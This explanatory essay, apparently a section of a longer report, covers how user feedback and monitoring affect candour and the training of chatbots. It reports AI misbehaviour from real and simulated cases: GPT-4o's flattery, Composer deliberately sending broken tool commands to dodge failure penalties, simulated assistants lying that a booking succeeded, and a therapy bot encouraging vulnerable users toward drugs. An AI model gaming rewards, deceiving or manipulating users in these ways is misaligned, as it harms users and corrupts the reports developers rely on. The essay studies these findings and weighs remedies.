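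The product could get worse while complaints fall. In an invented example, users complain about 10% of bad answers on code and 2% of bad answers on mental health. The company tests a change that, per 1,000 conversations, removes two bad answers on code but adds three on mental health. Complaints fall by 0.14 per 1,000 conversations, so the company releases it. After ten such releases, complaints have fallen by 1.4 per 1,000 conversations and bad answers have risen by 10. If users had complained about 10% of bad answers on both subjects, the first change would have raised complaints, and the company would have rejected it.

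Companies usually compare versions in an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users and the old one to others. Random assignment spreads cautious users evenly between the groups, but the comparison is still skewed if one version gives more answers that people are reluctant to criticise.

A developer also can't rely for long on judgements it collected before people knew about a monitor. When Nie and colleagues updated Meta's social characters, their reward models quickly went out of date. A reward model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on only 50.3% of pairs from the next batch of interactive chats, no better than guessing.

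### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered people. According to the longer of OpenAI's two accounts, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the flattery worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account estimates how much each change contributed.

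Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the company judges A/B tests partly by thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If ratings reward flattery during training, a test that relies on the same kind of ratings is likely to reward flattery too.

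Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify flattery as the problem, and the company's release process did not test for it. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

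The episode shows how much weight user ratings can carry, both in training and in the decision to release a model. It is not evidence that monitoring made users less candid, because people who gave the flattering model a thumbs-up may simply have liked it.

### What can interrupt the loop

Tests that don't depend on users' ratings can interrupt the loop if they check for the right fault. OpenAI's automated tests met the first condition but also failed to detect the flattery, while some human testers vaguely sensed that something was wrong.

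Users can also interrupt a feedback loop by leaving or using the product less. Nie and colleagues saw this with the twelfth of their 15 versions. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats an unusually high score, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

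Losing dissatisfied users can also hide a problem. If 20 of 100 users are dissatisfied and half of those 20 leave, the dissatisfied share falls from 20% to about 11%. The remaining users, who minded the fault least, then judge the next version.

Public criticism avoids some of these difficulties because users can post under another name and choose how much of a conversation to show. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". Flattery is easy to complain about in public because a screenshot of absurd praise embarrasses the company more than the user. Someone whose chatbot encouraged her suicidal thoughts is less likely to post the conversation.

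### Training on live behaviour

Few people rate answers, so some companies also train on what users do. Cursor used this method for Tab, a model that suggests code as a programmer types. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If both versions had the same number of opportunities to suggest code, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total, with fewer interruptions.

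Cursor later applied the method to Composer, which makes larger changes to a program. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often in the same test in which dissatisfied replies fell. Whether an edit stays is harder to distort than a rating, because a programmer who is afraid to complain will still delete code that doesn't work. But she might keep a mediocre edit because fixing it would take too long.

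Composer learned to exploit gaps in the data. At first, the engineers discarded any example in which it sent an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer began sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also began asking questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The engineers changed the reward to stop both behaviours.

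The broken commands kept failures out of the training data, which had much the same effect as selective silence. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, so each attempt amounts to a bug report. This argument is more convincing for code, where failures are usually visible, than for advice.

Han and colleagues ran into a different problem when they trained Meta's chatbot to get more hearts from users. Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The most heavily trained version used "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and sometimes kept saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

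Their reward model predicted users' reactions well across ten versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the change in hearts during live tests. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. The researchers recommend using its scores to help decide which versions to release, alongside separate checks for accuracy, helpfulness and safety. A company that skipped those checks would train and select its models on the same incomplete signal.

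Nie and colleagues saw similar patterns in thumbs-up ratings. Users rarely rewarded a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer later, and they often gave a thumbs-up during goodbyes, when flattery is common. This was one reason the team did not use the ratings directly as a reward.

### Manipulation in simulations and real conversations

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what could happen if a developer trained on such feedback without adequate safeguards. They repeatedly trained language models to earn approval from users played by other language models. In one scenario, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to mark the assistant down if it mentioned an error. The assistant learned to say the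 booking had succeeded.

In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use and rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. When the researchers changed the mix so that only 2% of users responded this way, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could recognise them from background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although the researchers found that the result did not rely on this particular cue.

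Good feedback from the other 98% therefore did not protect the susceptible users. If people who are less candid when monitored share a recognisable trait, such as a stigmatised illness, a model might learn to serve them badly while still serving everyone else well, and overall ratings would barely change. Williams and colleagues did not test this.

The safeguards tested had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to stop the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour, but it made models look safer on standard tests. When an AI judge removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success and instead learned to talk users out of the trip.

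These results depend on feedback that the researchers designed to reward harm. They show what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how often real people give it.

Later evidence from live products is less extreme. GPT-4o became more flattering, Meta's chatbot said goodbye too often, and Composer sent broken commands, but none of the companies' accounts describes a model that singled out vulnerable people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence about real users. The study used software to classify more than 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations by whether Claude might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions.

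Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of regretting that they had acted on Claude's judgement or sent messages it wrote. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. They were probably being candid, since they did not know that anything had gone wrong.

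Sharma and colleagues also examined whether training would make the problem worse. They wrote 360 prompts likely to produce such answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model to pick the best answers. Picking more selectively did not much change the share of harmful answers. Users' approval of such answers had not given the reward model a strong preference for them, but the reward model did not correct the problem either.

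### Once users know that swearing counts

Implicit feedback seems to help companies avoid relying on dishonest ratings, but it helps less once users learn what the company collects. Since the leak of Claude Code's source, a lower count of frustrated messages could mean that users are happier, or that they have stopped typing their frustration. A higher count could mean that they are angrier, or that some are swearing deliberately, hoping an engineer will notice.

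A little masking could easily be mistaken for progress. If users made one in twenty of their irritated replies polite, the count would fall by 5%, more than the 3.13% drop in dissatisfied replies that Cursor reported for Composer. Cursor's result would probably hold up despite masking, because Cursor tested two groups over the same period and masking would reduce irritated replies in both. Masking would be a bigger problem in a comparison between releases from before and after a leak.

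Sincere irritation is also hard to train on. Liu and colleagues tested whether models improve more when training includes what users said was wrong, and not only that they were unhappy. The added detail helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Actions that serve the user's own purposes are more reliable feedback than signs of emotion. A programmer has little reason to keep broken code just because someone is watching. But chatbots also give advice that people follow away from the screen. If someone takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice and never mentions it, the conversation looks the same as if she had ignored the advice.

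### Complaints that expose the complainant

Someone who reports a dangerous conversation with a chatbot may have to reveal much more than what they asked about. For example, a chatbot might agree with a man, over dozens of messages, that his neighbours are spying on him, and he might threaten them before realising that he was wrong. The developer would need the whole conversation to understand how the chatbot encouraged him, but that conversation would also record his plans and threats.

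A user who notices a fault may have reasons not to report it even if he trusts the developer's motives. If he used Claude, a thumbs-down would send Anthropic the whole conversation, and he may have heard that the company reports some threats to the police. He could describe the problem without attaching the conversation, but then the safety team would struggle to check his account or reproduce the fault.

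Sharma and colleagues found real conversations with some of these features. In about 50 of them, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality, and some appeared to have ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most still held these beliefs, so they had no reason to complain. In another group of about 50, people had sent messages that Claude wrote or coached them on, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once and so had a reason to complain, but the evidence was a private quarrel.

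Chatbot histories now contain a lot of sensitive personal information. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 138,000 conversations from 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories. Health was the most common topic, at about 10%, and by mid-2025 most participants had disclosed personal data. Sensitive use may be more common than it was in this sample, because people with the most to hide were probably less willing to donate. Safety complaints are likely to be underrepresented in the same way.

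A small number of serious complaints therefore doesn't show that serious harm is rare. The reports a developer receives may come mostly from people with little to hide, such as researchers who deliberately provoked a bad answer. People other than the user can sometimes report harm without exposing their own conversations. The woman who sued OpenAI over her stalker's use of ChatGPT, for example, was complaining about his chats. But a victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

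### Harms that nobody reports

Monitoring can reveal harms that users don't notice or won't report. For their main analysis, Sharma and colleagues used an Anthropic tool to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations. The tool summarises and groups them so that researchers can study patterns without reading everyone's messages. Anthropic estimates that the most severe cases occur in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. Signs of severe vulnerability were more common, at about 1 in 300.

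A safety team that relied on ratings could have drawn the wrong conclusion, because users rated the risky conversations unusually highly. Turning off all monitoring might make some users more candid, but it would remove one of the few ways to find users who don't know a chatbot is harming them.

The software makes mistakes, and Sharma and colleagues could use it only on single conversations, so they usually couldn't tell what a person did afterwards. Someone also has to check the software's judgements against human ones, which requires conversations that reviewers have permission to read. In a study of how people use Claude for advice, coaching and similar purposes, Anthropic did this with conversations from users who had submitted feedback or reported bugs. If fear of monitoring makes people less willing to submit feedback, the company will also have fewer conversations for checking the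 software, and they may be less typical.

Changes in candour can also affect what the monitor detects. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have become riskier, but they also suggest that users may have grown more comfortable revealing that they were vulnerable, or that more vulnerable people had begun to give feedback. If users became more guarded, the rate of such conversations in the data could fall even if users were no safer.

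Karnam and colleagues raise a similar concern about WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users knew that their chats would be shared. Its heavy users averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6.0 among people who donated their ChatGPT histories. WildChat users may have been more reserved because they knew others would see their chats, but they were also using a different service, so caution may explain only part of the gap, or none of it.

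## Ways to protect and measure candour

A company that switched off all its monitoring would miss the harms nobody reports. If it keeps some monitoring, it needs other ways to get frank complaints. It could make complaints harder to trace, restrict what its staff can do with them, or collect answers that reveal little about any one person. Nobody seems to have tested these remedies on feedback about an AI, so the evidence comes mostly from surveys and aviation.

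### Anonymous feedback

An anonymous form lets a user report that a chatbot told her to stop taking her medication without adding the complaint to her account.

Anonymity may affect who responds more than how candidly they respond. *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate* describes a trial that posted questionnaires on sexual assault, mental health and other subjects to 324 male US veterans who had applied for disability benefits. The questionnaire had three versions, ranging from potentially identifiable to completely anonymous. Response rates ranged from 56% to 63%, a difference that chance could explain. Estimates of sexual abuse ranged from 13.6% to 33.3%, with the highest from the version with the intermediate level of privacy, but these estimates are rough because each version drew only about 65 replies. The men who replied anonymously were among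 the respondents most similar to those who didn't reply, which suggests that anonymity brought in a more typical group. That would help a developer worried that people who give feedback differ from those who don't, even if anonymity made no individual more candid.

If feedback is anonymous, the developer can't ask follow-up questions or tell whether 40 complaints came from 40 people or from one. Removing names also changes the ratings, as it does when employees rate their managers, but the change doesn't show whether the named or anonymous ratings are more accurate.

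The rest of a complaint may also reveal more about a user than their name does. The company could let users choose which messages to attach and black out details such as their employer or home town, though engineers may need some of what users remove.

### Complaints without enforcement

A company could instead accept named complaints and promise not to use them against the sender. It would store the complaints where the staff who ban accounts and contact the police can't search them. Someone whose chatbot had encouraged his delusions could then send the whole conversation, including the parts that embarrass him.

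US aviation has done something similar since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants to hear about dangerous mistakes, but it also punishes people who make them. According to *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, the FAA realised that this would discourage people from reporting, so it asked NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA (2021) says that it removes the names of people and companies from reports, and that the FAA will not use the reports for disciplinary action. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* adds that people who report get limited immunity from enforcement.

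Reports rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. Confidentiality can't explain the whole increase, because air traffic also grew. Pilots also have a stronger reason to report than chatbot users do. The FAA may find out about a pilot's mistake anyway, so reporting it can protect her, whereas a chatbot user is usually safest if she says nothing.

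An outside body for AI complaints could receive conversations, remove identifying details and report the faults to developers. It would most help people who can't easily complain to the company they deal with directly, such as employees whose manager chose the tool. Aviation also has a model for this, the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which the FAA and an employer usually bring in a third party, such as a union. The FAA counts 767 of these programmes at 262 operators.

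An outside body would cost money and slow down repairs, and it might remove details that engineers need. It also could not promise complete protection. The aviation system excludes accidents and criminal offences, and a body that learned of a planned attack would have to act. The body should tell people about such exceptions in advance. Some people would then keep quiet, but it would probably do more damage if users learned of an exception from a news story.

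### Emotional data and hidden ratings

A company that measures frustration could commit to using the data only to compare releases, and not to set prices, target advertising or assess employees. It could also make misuse difficult. For example, a check for swear words could run on the user's own computer and send the company only a daily total. But the company then could not find out what had made people angry or help someone in distress. It is unknown whether such limits would make people more expressive.

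The company could also keep ratings out of the assistant's memory and tell users that it does, which would reassure anyone who fears retaliation. The benefit would probably be small, as it was when Airbnb hid reviews, but so would the drawbacks. The main one is that an assistant can't correct an answer if it doesn't know the user disliked it, so the interface would need separate buttons for "try again" and "tell the company".

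### Promises and secrecy

Many of these remedies work only if people believe the company. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a meta-analysis of survey experiments, found that stronger assurances did not improve responses in general, but helped slightly when the questions were sensitive. Karpa found that an assurance of encryption made no measurable difference in Kazakhstan. Companies should therefore favour protections that outsiders can check, such as published code or a separate organisation with its own legal duties, over more assurances in the privacy policy.

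Keeping monitoring secret protects candour only until people find out, as they did about Claude Code's frustration check. They may then also stop believing the company's true statements about its other monitoring.

Keeping a check secret would be objectionable even if nobody found out. People can't consent to a check they don't know about, or challenge its mistakes. The company would also be getting frank messages from people who might not have written them if they had known about it.

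### Randomised response

*Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed a survey method that protects people's privacy even from the interviewer. Suppose a company wants to know how many users have received dangerous advice from its chatbot. Each user privately spins a spinner, which assigns her the question "Have you received dangerous advice?" with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise the opposite question, "Have you received no dangerous advice?" She reports only "yes" or "no", so the company doesn't know which question she answered.

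If π is the true share of users who received dangerous advice, then:

*share saying yes = 0.75 × π + 0.25 × (1 − π) = 0.25 + 0.5 × π*

If 35% say yes, the estimate of π is (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 20%. This is the same correction as for randomly flipped labels, and it works here because the spinner produces errors in both directions at a known rate.

The estimate is much less precise than one from honest direct answers. With *n* people, the variances are:

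- *Honest direct answers:* 0.20 × 0.80 / *n* = 0.16 / *n*
- *Randomised response:* 0.35 × 0.65 / (0.5² × *n*) = 0.91 / *n*

The second is about 5.7 times the first, so the company needs 5.7 times as many people for the same precision. With 1,000 people, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points instead of 2.5.

That can be worth accepting if people lie when asked directly. If half of those who received dangerous advice deny it, a direct survey will produce an estimate of about 10% however many people take part. With 1,000 people, randomised response has a smaller overall error than a direct survey if more than about one in seven affected users would deny receiving such advice when asked directly, assuming everyone follows the spinner honestly.

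The protection is only partial. In this example, if a person answers "yes", the probability that she received dangerous advice rises from 20% to 43%. A spinner closer to 50:50 would protect her better, but the company would need to survey more people to get an equally precise estimate. At exactly 50:50, the answers would contain no information.

### Whether people trust the spinner

Research on randomised response has had mixed results. Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, found six studies that could check people's answers against the truth. On average, 38% of answers were wrong under randomised response and 49% under other methods. In one study, the error rate was 11%, compared with 25% in face-to-face interviews. In another, randomised response did worse, at 28% against 16%. A separate analysis of 32 studies without such checks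 also favoured randomised response, which tended to do better on more sensitive topics.

A later test was less favourable. Höglinger and Jann, in *More is not always better* (2018), recruited 6,505 people online to play dice games in which they could cheat to win $2. The researchers then asked the players whether they had cheated, and compared the answers with the cheating observed or estimated from the laws of chance. Two common versions of randomised response did not reduce misreporting. In a third, the *crosswise model*, players considered a sensitive question and a harmless one, and said only whether their two answers were the same. Fewer cheaters escaped detection, but more honest players appeared to have cheated. Overall, no version did better than asking directly.

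Those false positives cast doubt on studies that treat a higher estimate as a more honest one. In *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, Schnell and Thomas compared 141 estimates with the results of direct questions and found an average difference of 4.88 points. People may have answered more truthfully under the crosswise model, or they may have misunderstood its instructions.

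People can also understand the method and still refuse to follow it. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (Vosgerau, 2018) reports nine experiments in which some people worried that an innocent answer would look like a confession. With Warner's spinner set to 0.75, at least 25% of people should say yes even if nobody has received dangerous advice. If only 22% do, the formula gives an impossible estimate of −6%. Some estimates in those experiments were negative.

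A chatbot could spare users confusing instructions by randomising their answers for them. When a user pressed thumbs-down, software on her device would change it to a thumbs-up a quarter of the time before sending it. She would have to trust the software, and she might be annoyed to learn that it sometimes turned her complaint into praise. The method also works only for ratings and other fixed choices, so it can't disguise a written complaint or an attached conversation.

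### Local differential privacy

Randomised response is an early example of what computer scientists now call *local differential privacy*. Software, or the person herself, adds randomness to an answer before anyone else sees it. For any two possible true answers, A and B, and any report, the method must satisfy:

*P(report if the truth is A) ≤ e^ε × P(report if the truth is B)*

Here ε measures how much a report can reveal, though it stood for the error rate in the correction for false labels. A smaller ε means more privacy. With Warner's spinner, a "yes" is at most 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 times as likely under one truth as under the other, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

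In *central* differential privacy, the company collects everyone's true answers and adds random noise later, for example during training. This usually requires less noise, but people must trust the company with their true answers. In *Using Illustrations to Communicate Differential Privacy Trust Models* (2022), participants who understood the explanations reasonably well were more willing to share data under the local version (average rating 5.06, against 4.44), but participants in a second experiment thought the two versions were about equally private. *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020) found that people shared more in response to highly sensitive questions when told about differential privacy. Both studies were about sharing personal data, not criticising a product.

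Repeated answers weaken the protection. If a user answers the same question 11 times, with a new spin each time, the majority of her reports will match the truth about 97% of the time. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) shows that randomised response becomes much less useful when it has to protect everything a person contributes and each person supplies many labels. This seriously limits its use with paid annotators.

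### Private preference labels

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, applied the method to the comparisons that train reward models. They combined it with the Bradley–Terry model and designed a training formula that corrects for the flipped labels. They proved that the extra error is proportional to 1 / (e^ε − 1) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Lowering ε from 1.1 to 0.1 makes the extra error about 19 times as large, so cancelling the increase would take about 360 times as many labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) extends the theory to labels that are both randomised and corrupted, which is closer to what a company would get if some people still misreported.

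Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, measured how much privacy protection reduces a model's accuracy in predicting human preferences. They trained a small Qwen model on a public dataset of these preferences and checked how often it favoured the answer people had preferred. Without privacy protection, it did so for 64.8% of test pairs. With randomised response at ε = 1, which flips about 27% of labels, the figure was 60.3%. Their own method reached 63.6%. It leaves the labels unchanged and randomly changes the size and direction of each training step in a way that keeps the average step the same.

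That method won't reassure someone who fears the developer, because the developer still has her true preference. It protects her from people who study the trained model. It also assumes that the prompts and answers aren't secret, which is wrong for a conversation about someone's illness.

Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, also added randomness after combining people's answers, which came from a survey about values. Randomised response generally did better than adding noise during training, and with a large enough ε it did about as well as no protection. But they calculated that at ε = 9 it would change, on average, fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels, so it provided hardly any privacy.

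These experiments show how much accuracy a developer loses by protecting raters, but they used answers that people had already given, so they can't show whether protected raters would be more candid.

### A test of monitoring notices

A company could measure how monitoring affects candour by showing a truthful notice to randomly chosen users. The notice might appear beside the feedback buttons and say that software checks some conversations for signs of frustration. The company would then compare the ratings, complaints and corrections of users who saw the notice with those of users who didn't.

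It would also need a measure of answer quality that doesn't depend on users' feedback. If people who see the notice complain less, they may be holding back, or they may be asking safer questions and getting better answers. Reviewers who don't know which group a user was in could grade the answers, and automated tests could check code. Better still, the company could give everyone the same few tasks, with faults planted in the answers. It could then count how many people reported the faults and how many gave the faulty answers a thumbs-up.

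Suppose 20% of people normally report the fault, and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 17%, which is close to the size of the effect in Kazakhstan. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.83) / 0.03² ≈ 2,600*

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call *power*. A smaller test, with 300 people per group, would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so it could show no significant effect despite a large loss of candour.

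Ordinary ratings would require far more data because they are rare. If users rate 0.6% of turns, as the Google developers did, detecting the same proportional fall would take about 107,000 turns per group. It would take even more if each user contributed many turns, since one person's turns tend to be alike. To find out whether the notice reduced complaints about mental health by 3 points more than complaints about code, the company would need about four times as many people in total as for the basic test.

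### Separating notice, monitoring and use

Suppose a company starts detecting frustration, announces it and trains on the results, all in the same month. Complaints then fall by a fifth. The announcement may have made users cautious. The monitor may have helped the assistant respond better to angry people, or the training may have improved the model. The company can't tell these explanations apart unless it varies the three things separately:

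| What the company varies | What it keeps the same | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people see a notice | Monitoring and use of the data | The effect of awareness on feedback |
| Whether software monitors the conversation | The notice and the stated use | Any effect of detection itself, such as a gentler reply |
| Whether the company trains on the data | The notice and the monitoring | The effect on later versions of the model |

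The last comparison requires a separate version of the model for each group. Otherwise, everyone would use a model trained on one group's feedback. If the company also wants to know how people react to different uses of their data, it has to tell each group how it will use their data, and then do what it said.

An honest study is harder to design, because the company shouldn't tell people that software is monitoring them if it isn't, or monitor others without their knowledge. It could tell everyone that software will check a random half of conversations, which is true for every participant, and ask them to agree to this. The company could then repeat the statement beside the feedback buttons for only some of them. This would measure the effect of a reminder, which may be smaller than the effect of first learning about monitoring.

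Participants should be free to leave the study, and the company shouldn't use what they write in it to penalise them. The company would still have to respond to emergencies, and to tell participants this at the start. If the participants are employees, their managers shouldn't see who took part or what they said.

The planted faults also have to be harmless. A researcher can plant a broken line of code or a wrong date, but not a dangerous dose of medicine or a reply that encourages self-harm. The experiment therefore can't directly measure whether people would report the most serious faults. For those, researchers could show volunteers an invented conversation and ask whether they would report it. Their answers would be weaker evidence, because an invented conversation reveals nothing private about the volunteers, who may overestimate how willing they would be to send their own.
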